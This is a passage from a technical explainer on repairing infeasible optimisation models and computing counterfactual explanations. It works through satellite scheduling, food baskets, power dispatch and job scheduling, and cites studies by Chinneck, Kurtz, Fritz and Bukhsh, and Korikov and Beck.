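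With two windows the difference is trivial, since the first version needs only one split. Suppose the operator wants to admit 20 rejected orders at once, each with its own pair of windows and the same numbers as A. The relaxation of the first version has an optimal value of 111, while the true optimum is 400. The solver has to close that gap by splitting on one order after another, and the number of branches can double with each order, whereas the rewritten version still needs no splits.

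Modern solvers make this kind of improvement themselves when a rule contains a single decision. Rules that several pictures share are less simple. If satellite 2 might also take a 0.7 GB picture for order C before its next contact, the storage rule is $1.8x_2 + 0.7x_C \le 1.6 + \Delta_{\text{margin}}$, where $x_C$ is 1 if it does. Two rules then do better than one:

$$\Delta_{\text{margin}} \ge 0.2\,x_2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{margin}} \ge 0.2\,x_2 + 0.7\,(x_2 + x_C - 1).$$

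The second rule requires 0.9 GB, exactly the shortage, if the satellite takes both pictures, and adds nothing to the first rule if it takes only one. Both rules assume that no contact empties the memory in between. If one might, the shortage depends on that contact, and the 0.2 may be too high.

Fixed charges have the same problem. In the rule $\Delta_{\text{margin}} \le 0.5u$, a cut of 0.2 GB needs a $u$ of at least 0.4, so the relaxation counts only 4 of the approval's charge of 10. If the constant were a million instead of 0.5, the relaxation would count almost none of the charge. Optimisers call such a large constant a big-M. Chinneck warns that programs built on one are slow and numerically unreliable, and that the constant is hard to choose. One source of the unreliability is that solvers accept values of $u$ that are only nearly whole. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and a constant of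 a million, a $u$ that the solver treats as 0 still permits a change of 10 GB.

### Elastic programming and the solvers' own tools

Adding slack variables to an infeasible model is an old technique called elastic programming. Chinneck's version adds them to every rule. A rule $g(x) \le b$ becomes $g(x) - e \le b$, a rule $g(x) \ge b$ becomes $g(x) + e \ge b$, and an equation gets two slack variables, one for each direction. The solver then minimises the sum of all the slack variables.

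Chinneck also describes how to look for conflicts this way. After each solution, the elastic filter makes the stretched rules rigid and solves again, until no solution exists. With the example's prices, the margin stretches first, at a total price of 20. Once it is rigid, the cloud limit and the missing contact stretch, at a total price of 58. With all three rigid, A is impossible. The filter returns all three rules, so a deletion filter is then needed to isolate a conflict. The elastic filter has also produced the two corrections the operator might consider, but in larger models it can miss some because it never stretches the same rule twice.

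The relaxation tools in commercial solvers add slack variables automatically. Gurobi's tool adds them to the model itself, with names that contain "Art" (for artificial). The user chooses which rules and variable bounds to relax. This takes a single command and is convenient for a quick diagnosis, but the result differs from the program above in several ways.

- The added variables have no upper limits in Gurobi's examples, so the tool might propose cutting a 1.0 GB margin by 1.2 GB. The user can add the limits afterwards.
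- When Gurobi counts violations, it links them to binary variables with a constant of a million, because it does not know how far each limit may move.
- The tool stretches rules and bounds and leaves the coefficients alone, so it cannot suggest a smaller image.
- It cannot stretch a rule that the planner enforced by deleting options. According to AIMMS, the CPLEX version also excludes indicator constraints, which apply a rule only when a binary variable is 1. A cloud limit written as "if the satellite uses window 1, the forecast must be within the limit" would remain fixed.

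Stretching a rule can also produce a change the operator doesn't intend. The contact rule for window 1 limits $x_1$ to the number of later contacts, which is 0. If the tool stretches this rule by 1, the schedule contains a picture that never reaches the ground. A binary variable for a new contact instead adds an actual contact to the schedule, with a time, a place and an effect on the satellite's memory.

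### Repairing linear and convex models

Research on repair began with models that have no whole-number decisions. Barratt and colleagues trace automatic repair of linear models to a 1979 note by Roodman, *Post-Infeasibility Analysis in Linear Programming*. Roodman points out that a model with no feasible solution may be correct, in which case it is useful to learn that no solution exists. Kurtz and colleagues regard the search for the smallest change that restores feasibility as a simple version of a counterfactual explanation.

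The difficulty of finding the cheapest correction depends on which numbers can change and how the cost is calculated. If only right-hand sides can change and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, repairing a linear model means solving another linear model. If the cost is the number of constraints changed, the problem becomes much harder. Fischetti cites a 1993 result that finding the smallest set of constraints to remove is NP-hard even when the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, a property that normally lets solvers find whole-number solutions without any search.

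Adjustable coefficients also make the problem hard. Barratt and colleagues prove this using a model with the rules $x = \theta$ and $\theta x = x$, where $\theta$ is adjustable. Together, the rules require $\theta^2 = \theta$, so $\theta$ must be 0 or 1. Any problem with yes-or-no decisions can therefore be written as the repair of a linear model, even if changes carry no penalty. In their spacecraft example, the limits on fuel and thrust are right-hand sides, but the mass multiplies the velocity and the tilt limit multiplies the thrust. If the mass and the tilt limit were fixed, the repair would be a convex problem, which solvers can handle reliably.

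Because the general problem is hard, Barratt and colleagues use a heuristic. For any setting of the parameters, they calculate how far the model is from having a solution, a number that is 0 exactly when it has one. They then minimise a weighted sum of this number and the cost of the change, giving the cost less weight in each round until the number is practically 0. The method uses gradient descent, so it can settle on a repair that is cheaper than similar repairs but not the cheapest overall.

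An exact method for linear inequalities comes from Amaral, Júdice and Sherali, in *A Reformulation–Linearization–Convexification Algorithm for Optimal Correction of an Inconsistent System*. They let every coefficient and every right-hand side change, and minimise the sum of the squared changes. For a fixed plan $x$, the best repair is easy to calculate. If the plan exceeds a rule by $r$, the cheapest way to change that rule's numbers costs

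$$\frac{r^2}{1 + \|x\|^2},$$

where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $x$. What remains is to find the plan for which these costs add up to the least. The function has many valleys, so the algorithm divides the possible plans into boxes, calculates a lower bound for each box, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best plan.

Their small example has three rules that cannot all hold: $x_1 + x_2 \ge 7$, $x_2 \le 3$ and $2x_1 - x_2 \le -2$. If only the right-hand sides could change, the best repair would move them by 1, 1.5 and 0.5, at a cost of 3.5. With all the numbers adjustable, the cost falls to 0.14. The second rule, however, turns into

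$$-0.1067\,x_1 + 0.6805\,x_2 \le 3.0672.$$

If the original rule meant that a factory can make at most 3 tonnes of product 2, the repaired rule means that this limit rises as the factory makes more of product 1. The repair looks small only because every number in the model is equally free to change under the cost function. Amaral and colleagues recommend a version in which some rules are fixed, since real applications usually have rules that cannot change.

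Other measures of change are much easier to minimize, but they also give odd results. Amaral and colleagues report that minimizing the sum of the absolute changes takes at most $2n+1$ linear programs for a model with $n$ variables. An optimal repair then changes only the coefficients of a single variable, or only the right-hand sides. For squared changes, their algorithm was suitable for up to about 100 rules and 100 variables. Moosaei and Hladík (2021), in *On the optimal correction of infeasible systems of linear inequalities*, later reduced the same problem to a search over one number that solves a well-studied quadratic problem at each step.

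### Restoring feasibility in large planning models

Models with whole-number decisions need the mixed-integer version. Senthooran, Klapperstueck and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Centred Feasibility Restoration*, built one for software that lays out industrial plants in three dimensions. Its users can easily set requirements that conflict, such as a maximum distance below the minimum. Listing the conflicts took a long time and left users with hundreds to deal with, while reporting only the smallest change gave them too little choice.

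Their method adds slack variables to the rules that users can edit and leaves the others fixed. Many rules in a layout are alternatives, such as "pump A is to the left of pump B or above it". The software translates each alternative into a conditional rule that applies when its binary variable is 1. The researchers put the slack inside the condition:

$$b = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; c^{\top}x \le d + s.$$

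The slack then measures the violation of an alternative only when that alternative is in use. The cloud rule for window 1 has the same structure, because the cloud limit applies only if the satellite uses that window.

The program can use either of two objectives. The first minimises the number of rules that change and then the total amount of change. The second minimises the largest single change and then the total. On a test plant with 19 pieces of equipment, 20 pipes and four deliberate conflicts, the program changed four rules by a total of 5,506 units of length in 13 seconds with the first objective. With the second, it changed seven rules by a total of 5,000 in less than a second. Listing all the conflicts in this plant took more than three hours.

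On the largest plants, with 217 pieces of equipment, many runs reached the two-hour limit. The slow cases had rules that required equipment to be placed symmetrically, which involve absolute values. An absolute value in the objective needs only the two inequalities given earlier, because the solver minimizes it. A rule that two distances be equal does not minimize the absolute values, so the program needs extra binary variables to represent them.

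The researchers recommend combining the methods. The software lists the conflicts, the user chooses which rules she is willing to change, and a second program with slack in only those rules calculates how much to change each one.

*Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026) also uses conflicts to keep the repair program small when assigning trains to platforms. A machine-learning model first fixes the routes of some trains, which speeds up planning but can make the problem infeasible. When that happens, the solver extracts a conflict, and a small mixed-integer program decides which of the fixed routes in it to release, using one binary variable per route. The system repeats this until a plan exists or it reaches a set number of rounds. Like other repairs that take one conflict at a time, this may change more than necessary.

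### Difficulty, and when trying every combination is enough

Letting the settings vary makes the planner's problem larger but not a harder kind of problem. The planner determines whether any schedule obeys the rules, while the correction program determines whether any change within a given budget allows a schedule that obeys the changed rules. A proposed solution to either problem can be checked quickly, which is what puts both in the class NP. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* draws on a proof that feasibility problems with whole numbers remain in NP when they include products of two variables, which adjustable coefficients introduce. Requiring the planner to choose A would add the claim that no other schedule scores better, which is harder to check, and Goerigk and colleagues note that exact methods for that version work only on small models.

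A problem of the same kind can still take longer to solve in practice. For the plant with four conflicts, the original problem has 1,532 constraints, and the version that minimises the number of changed rules has 6,638.

If there are few settings, the planner doesn't need a mixed-integer program. In the example, the cloud limit has two useful values, 20% and 28%, because A has no other cloudy window. The contact has two values, and the margin has six if it moves in steps of 0.1 GB. The planner can test each of the 24 combinations by trying to schedule A. Testing them in order of increasing cost is faster. The combinations with costs of 0, 8, 10 and 18 fail, and the fifth, which cuts the margin at a cost of 20, succeeds. Even if each test took 210 milliseconds, the longest Khan's planner needed for any schedule, five tests would take about a second.

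This approach also avoids the problem of the deleted windows, because the planner rebuilds its model for every test. It doesn't need access to the planner's rules, only a way to change the settings and require A. But each additional option doubles the number of combinations, so 30 possible contacts give more than a billion.

Finding the smallest sufficient change to a single adjustable limit is easy, even if the limit can take many values. If a cut of 300 MB makes A possible, any larger cut does too, so the operator can halve the remaining range with each test. One test shows whether the full 500 MB cut is enough. If it is, nine more tests find the smallest sufficient cut to the megabyte.

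## When the plan is allowed but the planner prefers another: linear models

Cutting satellite 2's storage margin makes order A possible at a cost of 20, but the planner still chooses B, because B scores 6 and A scores 3. For A to be scheduled without being forced in, some schedule that includes it must score at least as high as the best schedule without it. Raising A's priority, which had no effect while A was impossible, can now achieve this.

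### Weak, strong and relative counterfactuals

Kurtz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of counterfactual, which lead to different corrections here. A weak counterfactual makes at least one optimal plan satisfy the request, and a strong one makes every optimal plan satisfy it. A relative one requires only a feasible plan that satisfies the request and has an objective value of at most $\rho$ times the present optimum, where the user chooses $\rho$.

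With the margin cut, raising A's priority from 1 to 2 doubles its score to 6, which ties with B. This is the cheapest weak correction, at 20 + 15 = 35, but the planner may break the tie in B's favour. At priority 3, A scores 9 and beats B, so the cheapest strong correction costs 50. Opening window 1 is also a strong correction, since the planner would then schedule both orders, but it costs 58.

For the relative correction, suppose that a schedule with A must score at least 6. With the present priorities, only the route through window 1 meets this requirement, at 58. Kurtz and colleagues' definition uses the changed parameters, under which the margin cut with priority 2 meets it at 35.

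These figures also depend on $\alpha$, the weight of priority in Khan's score, which is 1 in the example. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, A would need priority 3 to tie with B and priority 4 to win. Winning through priority would then cost 65, so window 1 would become the cheapest strong correction.

| Aim | Cheapest correction, $\alpha = 1$ | Cheapest correction, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A is possible | Margin: 20 | Margin: 20 |
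| Weak | Margin, priority 2: 35 | Margin, priority 3: 50 |
| Strong | Margin, priority 3: 50 | Window 1: 58 |
| Relative, at least 6, present priorities | Window 1: 58 | Window 1: 58 |
| Relative, at least 6, new priorities | Margin, priority 2: 35 | Margin, priority 3: 50 |

The weak correction and the relative correction with new priorities are the same here because the best schedule without A scores 6 whatever the operator changes. In general, a change can also improve plans the user did not ask for.

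### The same request, three answers

This happens in the small food model, where Supplier 2 wants to sell 100 g of beans and 250 g of rice and can change only her prices. In their 2024 preprint, Kurtz and colleagues minimised the sum of her price changes, with $\rho = 1$ for the relative version. The solution to the relative version keeps her bean and rice prices the same and cuts her wheat price from 500 to 29.1.

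This odd advice follows from the arithmetic. Her beans and rice use up 4,774 of the present budget of 5,250, which leaves 476 for the 1,637.5 g of wheat that must supply nearly all the fat. Wheat makes up most of the basket's weight, so a small cut in its price saves more than the same cut on beans or rice. At the new price, the basket she asked for fits the budget, but when the researchers solved the model again, the optimal basket was 1,750 g of her wheat, for about 509, with no beans or rice.

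The weak answer, beans at 150 and rice at 75, requires price cuts totaling 2,545, compared with 471 for the relative answer, and only produces a tie with Supplier 1's wheat. The tied basket that meets her request contains 6.8 kg of rice.

The solver found no answer to the strong version in two hours, and none exists. Any basket of these products with 35 g of fat has at least 5,775 kcal and 210 g of protein, far more than the ration requires, so only the fat requirement affects the choice. The model allows up to 10 kg of each product, enough for any one of them to supply all the fat. Whatever the prices, the product with the cheapest fat is therefore an optimal basket by itself, so beans and rice can never both be in every optimal basket.

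When Supplier 2 could also change nutrient contents, the solver found a strong answer. She would give away beans that contain no energy and sell fat-free rice at 327.3, about the price at which it matches Supplier 1's wheat as a source of energy. The agency would then need the beans for fat and the rice for energy, so every optimal basket would include both. However, real beans that contain fat also contain energy, so she could not supply the beans this answer requires.

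### Writing optimality as a set of rules

A weak counterfactual must satisfy the condition that the plan is optimal, which is itself an optimisation problem. In linear models, duality replaces it with ordinary inequalities. Suppose the agency assigns a value $y_i \ge 0$ to each unit of nutrient $i$, so that no product's nutrients are worth more than its price. In symbols, $A^{\top}y \le c$. Any basket $x$ that meets the requirements then costs at least $b^{\top}y$, because

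$$c^{\top}x \;\ge\; (A^{\top}y)^{\top}x \;=\; y^{\top}(Ax) \;\ge\; y^{\top}b.$$

If a basket costs $b^{\top}y$, no basket can be cheaper. By the strong duality theorem, every optimal basket has nutrient values $y$ for which its cost equals $b^{\top}y$. In the small food model, fat is worth 150 per gram and the other nutrients nothing, so the bound is $35 \times 150 = 5{,}250$, the cost of the optimal basket.

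The weak problem therefore becomes a single program with $x$, $y$, $c$, $A$ and $b$ all unknown:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\inf\quad & \delta\big((c,A,b),(\hat c,\hat A,\hat b)\big) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & Ax \ge b,\quad x \ge 0 && \text{(the plan is feasible)}\\
& A^{\top}y \le c,\quad y \ge 0 && \text{(the values are consistent with the prices)}\\
& c^{\top}x \le b^{\top}y && \text{(the plan's cost equals the bound)}\\
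& x \in \mathcal{D},\quad (c,A,b) \in \mathcal{H}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from the present parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of plans with the requested property, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the change space. The equal-cost rule also accounts for the prices of 150 and 75. The chain of inequalities can hold with equality only if every product in the basket costs what its nutrients are worth. Beans contain 1 g of fat per 100 g, and rice 0.5 g.

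The program is bilinear because it multiplies pairs of unknowns, such as a price by a quantity. Fixing the parameters that the user cannot change removes some of these products. If only prices can change, for example, $Ax$ and $A^{\top}y$ become linear, but $c^{\top}x$ is still bilinear. It also becomes linear if the user specifies the whole basket in advance, a special case called inverse optimisation.

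A strong counterfactual needs a guarantee about every optimal plan. Suppose the request is a single rule, $w^{\top}x \le h$. Kurtz and colleagues take the optimal plan with the largest $w^{\top}x$ and apply duality again. The rule holds for every optimal plan if there are numbers $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, none of them negative, with

$$c^{\top}\gamma - b^{\top}\lambda \le h, \qquad \tau c - A^{\top}\lambda \ge w, \qquad A\gamma \ge \tau b.$$

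To see why, take any optimal plan $x$ and its values $y$. Then

$$w^{\top}x \le \tau c^{\top}x - \lambda^{\top}Ax \le \tau b^{\top}y - b^{\top}\lambda \le c^{\top}\gamma - b^{\top}\lambda \le h.$$

Each rule in the request needs its own $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, so a request with several rules makes the program much larger.

### Why the search is difficult

Kurtz and colleagues prove that the weak and strong problems are strongly NP-hard, even if only constraint parameters may change. They also show with small examples that the set of parameter values that work can have an awkward shape.

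The set of changes that work can lack part of its boundary, and then there may be no smallest change. Suppose the planner minimises $x \ge 0$ subject to $ax = a$, and $a$ is currently 0. The constraint then allows every $x \ge 0$, so the planner chooses $x = 0$. A user who wants $x \ge 1$ gets it from any positive $a$, however small, but not from $a = 0$, so no change is the smallest. The satellite example would have the same problem if priorities could be fractional. A would win outright with a priority of 2.1, 2.01 or 2.001, but would only tie with a priority of 2.

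The set can also be non-convex, so a point between two successful settings may fail. Suppose a planner maximises $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$ over the diamond $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1$. The present setting is $c = (1, 0)$, for which the planner picks the corner $(1, 0)$, but the user wants $x_1$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The corner $(0, 1)$ ties for best when $c = (1, 1)$, and the corner $(0, -1)$ ties for best when $c = (1, -1)$, so both settings are weak counterfactuals. The present setting lies halfway between them and is not a weak counterfactual.

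In this example, the settings that work form two wedges, $c_2 \ge |c_1|$ and $c_2 \le -|c_1|$, which touch only at $c = (0, 0)$. If $c_1$ must be at least 0.5, the wedges are disconnected. A method that improves a setting by small steps then stays in the wedge where it started, even if the cheapest change leads to the other.

Open sets also cause numerical problems. In the first example, $y$ in the weak program must be at least $1/a$, so it grows without limit as the solver pushes $a$ towards 0. Kurtz and colleagues report "stark numerical instabilities" with the weak and strong programs and suspect open sets as the cause. Tightening Gurobi's tolerances or switching off presolve, which simplifies a model before solving it, could change the answers considerably, and some answers then failed a check.

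A weak answer can be checked by solving the planner's model twice with the new parameters, once with the request as a rule and once without it. The answer is correct if the two optimal values are equal. For a strong answer, one ordinary solution that violates the request disproves the answer, but one that satisfies it does not prove the answer.

Goerigk and colleagues cite a recent heuristic for linear models that uses an alternating direction method to find weak counterfactuals quickly, but does not guarantee that they are the smallest.

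### How the relative problem becomes convex

The relative problem does not require optimality, so the values $y$ and the equal-cost rule disappear. The rules that remain are

$$c^{\top}x \le \rho\,\hat c^{\top}\hat x, \qquad Ax \ge b, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x \in \mathcal{D}, \qquad (c,A,b) \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $\hat x$ is the present plan. They still multiply prices and nutrient contents by quantities. Kurtz and colleagues remove these products with a substitution that goes back to George Dantzig's work on linear programming:

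$$w_j = c_j x_j, \qquad u_{ij} = a_{ij} x_j.$$

In the food model, $w_j$ is the money spent on product $j$, and $u_{ij}$ is the amount of nutrient $i$ that the product supplies. The budget becomes $\sum_j w_j \le \rho\,\hat c^{\top}\hat x$, the nutrient rules become $\sum_j u_{ij} \ge b_i$, and a price range $l_j \le c_j \le h_j$ becomes $l_j x_j \le w_j \le h_j x_j$. All of these constraints are linear. After solving, dividing $w_j$ by $x_j$ gives the new price. Supplier 2's 1,637.5 g of wheat has to cost 476, which is 29.1 per 100 g. If $x_j$ is 0, the product is not in the basket and its price can stay the same.

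The method assumes that quantities are not negative and that the change space and the set of requested plans are both bounded and convex, which rules out whole-number decisions. It also assumes that the numbers belonging to one decision vary independently of those belonging to another. This fails when a supplier can afford only a certain total of price cuts, or when a single number multiplies two decisions. Suppose $a$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is $a(x_1 - x_2) = 1$. Only the plans $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ can satisfy it, so the set of plans that can be made feasible is not convex. The size of A's image also multiplies two decisions, because it appears in the storage rules of both satellites.

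When the assumptions hold and the distance is continuous, the set of successful parameters includes its boundary, so a smallest relative change exists whenever at least one change works. Without the assumptions, the relative problem is also strongly NP-hard.

### The distance has to fit as well

The substitution makes the rules convex but may complicate the objective, because the size of a price change, $|c_j - \hat c_j|$, becomes $|w_j/x_j - \hat c_j|$, which divides one unknown by another. Kurtz and colleagues list distances that avoid this difficulty. If only one product's numbers can change, or if the objective is the largest change to any product, one can set a limit on the change, test whether a plan exists within that limit, and keep halving the range of possible limits until it is narrow enough. Each test is a convex problem.

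Another option is to multiply each change by the quantity bought. The term $x_j|c_j - \hat c_j|$ becomes $|w_j - \hat c_j x_j|$, and the problem becomes a linear model. The paper's large experiments use this version, but it measures something different. If only prices can change, the smallest weighted change is at least the cost, at present prices, of the cheapest basket that grants the request, minus the budget. For Supplier 2, that is 9,686.5 − 5,250 = 4,436.5, which is what it would cost the agency to include her beans and rice today. She can reach this figure through many different combinations of price cuts on beans and rice alone. The advice to sell wheat at 29.1 disappears, since a cut of 471 on 16.375 units of wheat counts as about 7,700.

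### Results on a realistic diet

The published version of the study replaces the two-supplier example with the full Syria data, using prices from the Amman region. Kurtz and colleagues measured changes as percentages, let each adjustable number change by up to 50%, and stopped the solver after ten minutes. The optimal basket contains milk, salt, maize, sugar, oil, wheat and WSB, a blended food. With only prices adjustable, the answers to three requests were as follows.

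| Request | Relative | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No milk and no wheat | WSB −22.4% (0.2 s) | Wheat +19.3%, WSB −18.3% (2.8 s) | Wheat +19.6%, WSB −18.3% (566 s) |
| 50% more maize | WSB −9.9% (0.1 s) | Maize −1.1%, wheat +26.2% (time limit) | Same after rounding (105 s) |
| At least 200 g of local products | Lentils −41.9% (1.4 s) | Lentils −50.0%, wheat +25.2% (time limit) | Same after rounding (time limit) |

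In the first row, the relative answer makes a basket without milk and wheat no more expensive than the current one. The weak and strong answers also raise the price of wheat, which removes it from the basket. The weak and strong answers differ very little in all three rows, because a slight extra change breaks the tie. For the local products, the solver had no useful lower bound on the strong answer after ten minutes, so it could not show that the answer was the smallest.

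The researchers then let the nutrient contents of five foods change as well. The price-only answers were still allowed, so the smallest possible change could not be larger than before. Yet the strong answers came out larger for all three requests, because the solver did not find the better ones in time. The percentages add up to 43.7 instead of 37.9 for the basket without milk and wheat, and to 122.6 instead of 75.2 for the local products. A user who received one of these answers could not know that a smaller change existed unless the software also reported how far the search was from a proof that the answer was the smallest.

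### The NETLIB experiments

To test the relative method on larger models, Kurtz and colleagues used 98 linear models from NETLIB, a public library of test problems, with up to 22,275 variables and 16,675 constraints. They picked three variables at random in each model and asked for each to rise by at least 5%, or fall by 5% where a bound prevented a rise. The coefficients of one, five or ten random variables could change by up to 100%, and the new plan could cost no more than the old one. They repeated this 20 times for each model with one, five and ten variables' coefficients allowed to change.

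The linear version never reached the half-hour time limit. For the largest models, finding a relative answer took 4 to 5 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds for solving the original model. Part of that gap arises because the average for relative answers excludes requests that turned out to be impossible. In the other size classes the two times were close, but building the model in Python took about 90% of the time for the original problem, so those times are of little use for judging the solver.

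The contrast is clearer with the bilinear version, which took 203 seconds on average and reached the time limit in 6% of cases with ten adjustable variables in the largest models. The two versions minimise different distances, however, so the linear one does not simply find the same answer faster. Its answers usually changed fewer numbers. Many requests had no answer. In the largest class, a relative counterfactual existed for 45% of the requests with one adjustable variable and 65% with ten.

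### Why a power station was not used

Britain's electricity system operator sometimes skips a cheap generator and uses a more expensive one, and the owners of the skipped generators want to know why. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) test the weak version on this question by computing the smallest change in electricity demand after which the operator's model would have used a given generator.

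Their small example has five nodes, five generators and lines that carry at most 240 MW each. The cheapest generator can produce 500 MW but runs at only 233.8 MW because some of the lines are full. The smallest change that brings it to 400 MW is to raise demand at one node from 140 to 190 MW. This relieves a different line from the one where extra capacity would save the most, so an engineer who looked only at the line with the largest saving would have missed the explanation. Nobody would raise demand just to run a generator more, but the answer shows how the day's demand differed from a day on which the generator would have run at 400 MW.

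The network model is linear. Fritz and Bukhsh replace the equal-cost requirement with an equivalent condition that, for every constraint, either its slack or its value $y_i$ must be zero. The solver can handle this either-or choice directly, or with a binary variable and a large constant for each constraint. A third method also uses 5,000 earlier solutions. If a constraint was always or never binding in those solutions, the method fixes its binary variable in advance, which shrinks the search but can exclude the best answer.

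They asked 200 questions on each of nine networks with 5 to 300 nodes, with a limit of ten minutes per question.

| Network | Direct method: answered, mean time | With past data: answered, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 89 nodes | 200 of 200, 5.9 s | 200 of 200, 0.3 s |
| 118 nodes | 153 of 200, 62.7 s | 200 of 200, 6.0 s |
| 300 nodes | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200, 6.6 s |

The shortcut barely increased the average change in demand on the 89-node network, from 2.65% of peak demand with the direct method to 2.68% with past data. On the 30-node network, it increased the average from 5.8% to 21.1%. Most of that increase came from the large constants, which alone raised the average to 18.1%. The researchers suspect that some of these constants were too small and excluded the best answers. There are no exact answers for the 300-node network, so it is unknown how close the fast answers come to the minimum.

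Fritz and Bukhsh also studied unit commitment, in which the operator decides hour by hour which generators to switch on. In their example, the steep rise in demand between 6 and 8 a.m. kept the operator from using the cheaper of two generators for the morning peak. If demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 MW lower, the operator could have used it. The duality argument doesn't apply to on-off decisions, so they used an iterative method for models with whole-number decisions. Within ten minutes it answered 162 of 200 questions on the 300-node system, and 183 with past data. This model leaves out the power lines, so only the 24 hourly totals of demand could change. They expect that a version with separate demands at every node could quickly become too hard for the method.

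## The same problem for integer models: difficulty and algorithms

The price argument that replaces optimality with inequalities in linear models fails when decisions must be whole numbers. Suppose a buyer needs 3 kg of flour, and the shop sells only 2 kg packs at 10 each. A price of 5 per kilogram gives a lower bound of 15 on the cost, but the cheapest purchase is two packs for 20. Requiring a plan's cost to equal the bound would reject the best plan. Methods for integer models therefore compare the requested plan directly with other plans.

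### Inverse optimisation and the cutting-plane loop

Inverse optimisation starts from a complete plan $x^{d}$ that the user wants and looks for the smallest change to the objective's parameters that makes it optimal. If the planner minimises $c^{\top}x$, the problem is

$$\min_{d}\; \sum_i |d_i - c_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d^{\top}x^{d} \le d^{\top}x \;\text{ for every feasible plan } x,$$

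where $d$ holds the new parameters. The rules are linear, but there is one for every feasible plan, and a schedule with a few dozen orders can have billions. The standard method, which Korikov and Beck (2021) describe in *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming* and attribute to Wang, writes down only the rules it needs. It guesses the cheapest parameters that satisfy the rules found so far, and solves the planner's problem with them. If the planner finds a better plan than $x^{d}$, that plan supplies a new rule and the loop repeats. Otherwise the guess is the answer.

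An invented example from the car factory shows how the loop works. One machine has to process brakes (2 hours, priority 1), mirrors (1 hour, priority 2) and doors (3 hours, priority 3). The planner minimises the sum of each job's priority times its finishing time, and chooses the order mirrors, doors, brakes, for a total of 20. The manager wants the order brakes, mirrors, doors, and can change only the brakes' priority $p$, which must be a whole number. Her plan's total is $2p + 24$.

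| Round | Priority tried | Planner's best plan | Its total | Manager's plan | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Mirrors, doors, brakes | 20 | 26 | $2p + 24 \le 6p + 14$, so $p \ge 3$ |
| 2 | 3 | Mirrors, brakes, doors | 29 | 30 | $2p + 24 \le 3p + 20$, so $p \ge 4$ |
| 3 | 4 | Her plan, tied with the last | 32 | 32 | None |

Priority 4 is the smallest that works because, as in the hitting-set method, each guess is the smallest that satisfies the rules found so far. The calculation needed only two of the five rival sequences. Priority 4 is a weak counterfactual because of the tie, and a strong one needs priority 5.

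Every guess before the last one fails, so an operator who stops the loop early has a lower bound on the size of the change needed but no change that works.

### When one extra solution is enough

Sometimes no loop is needed. Korikov and colleagues studied requests about one decision, where only that decision's own weight in the objective can change. If the decision is yes or no and the planner maximises a score, the new weight is

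$$\text{old weight} + \text{(best score)} - \text{(best score with the request granted)}.$$

The planner has already computed the best score, so this only requires solving the model once more, with the request added as a rule. For order A after the margin cut, the formula gives $3 + 6 - 3 = 6$, which A reaches at priority 2, as in the weak correction found earlier. The formula is exact because raising A's weight adds the same amount to the score of every schedule that contains A and doesn't change the other scores.

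An appointment is harder, because every timetable includes the patient at some time, so raising her weight changes all their totals. Korikov and colleagues show that the gap between timetables that meet the request and those that don't still closes steadily as the weight rises. In the factory, each extra priority level adds 2 to the total of a plan that finishes the brakes by hour 2, and at least 3 to any other plan. Once a priority is high enough, every higher one is too, so a binary search finds the smallest. The upper limit for the search is 24, the amount the mirrors and doors contribute to the total of the manager's plan. The search takes at most five steps, and each solves the planner's problem once with the request and once without it.

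### Requests about several decisions

A customer might ask why order A doesn't arrive in two days and order B in five. Korikov and Beck allow any number of fixed decisions like these, provided that only the weights of those decisions can change. They prove that two steps are then enough. The planner first solves its problem with the request added, and the loop then makes the resulting plan optimal. All plans that grant the request agree on the decisions whose weights can change, so new weights change all their totals by the same amount and the best of these plans stays the best.

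Korikov and Beck also replaced the solver with one based on constraint programming, which describes a problem through rules such as "these jobs may not overlap" and eliminates values that cannot occur. This approach often suits scheduling. They tried it for guessing the weights, for solving the planner's problem, and for both. They also added early stopping. If, after one second on the planner's problem, the solver has found a plan better than the requested one, the loop uses that plan without waiting for proof that it is the best.

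They tested knapsack problems, in which the planner picks the most valuable items that fit a weight limit, with 20 to 40 items. Mixed-integer programming in both roles answered all 180 questions within the limit of five minutes. For scheduling on one machine, where jobs become available at different times, they asked 60 questions about problems with 15 jobs:

| Guessing the weights | Solving the planner's problem | Answer found | Proved that none exists | Out of time |
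|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint programming | Constraint programming | 3 | 0 | 57 |
| Mixed-integer | Constraint programming | 7 | 31 | 22 |
| Mixed-integer | Constraint programming, early stopping | 11 | 45 | 4 |
| Mixed-integer | Mixed-integer | 14 | 43 | 3 |
| Mixed-integer | Mixed-integer, early stopping | 15 | 43 | 2 |

Korikov and Beck rate the third combination the best for scheduling because of its average time, but it left no fewer questions unsolved than mixed-integer programming alone. Early stopping clearly helped constraint programming, probably because such a solver can find the best plan early and then take a long time to prove that it is the best.

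Most of these questions had no answer, although the researchers had built them from feasible schedules. The customer specifies exact start times, and changing priorities can't produce every start time. For example, if she asks for a time that leaves the machine idle while her job is ready, a higher priority only makes an earlier start more attractive. Asking for a job to finish by a certain time avoids this particular problem.

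Korikov lifted both restrictions in his thesis, so that a request can be any set of linear or quadratic rules and every weight in the objective can change. Many plans may satisfy such a request, and the best of them can vary with the weights. His algorithm, NCXplain, therefore guesses the weights and the plan together, which means multiplying unknowns by one another. In one test on knapsack problems, the algorithm had to explain why the planner had not chosen at least 75% of a group of items. Within 30 minutes, it answered 88% of cases for groups of 33 items and 60% for groups of 100. It could solve most problems with up to about 500 yes-or-no decisions. Guessing took at least 90% of the time, and solving the planner's problem took very little.

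Every question in these tests had an answer, partly because setting every weight to zero except that of one item in the requested plan always counted as an answer. Such an answer is unhelpful, so an operator would have to limit how far other people's weights may fall, and then some questions would again have no answer.

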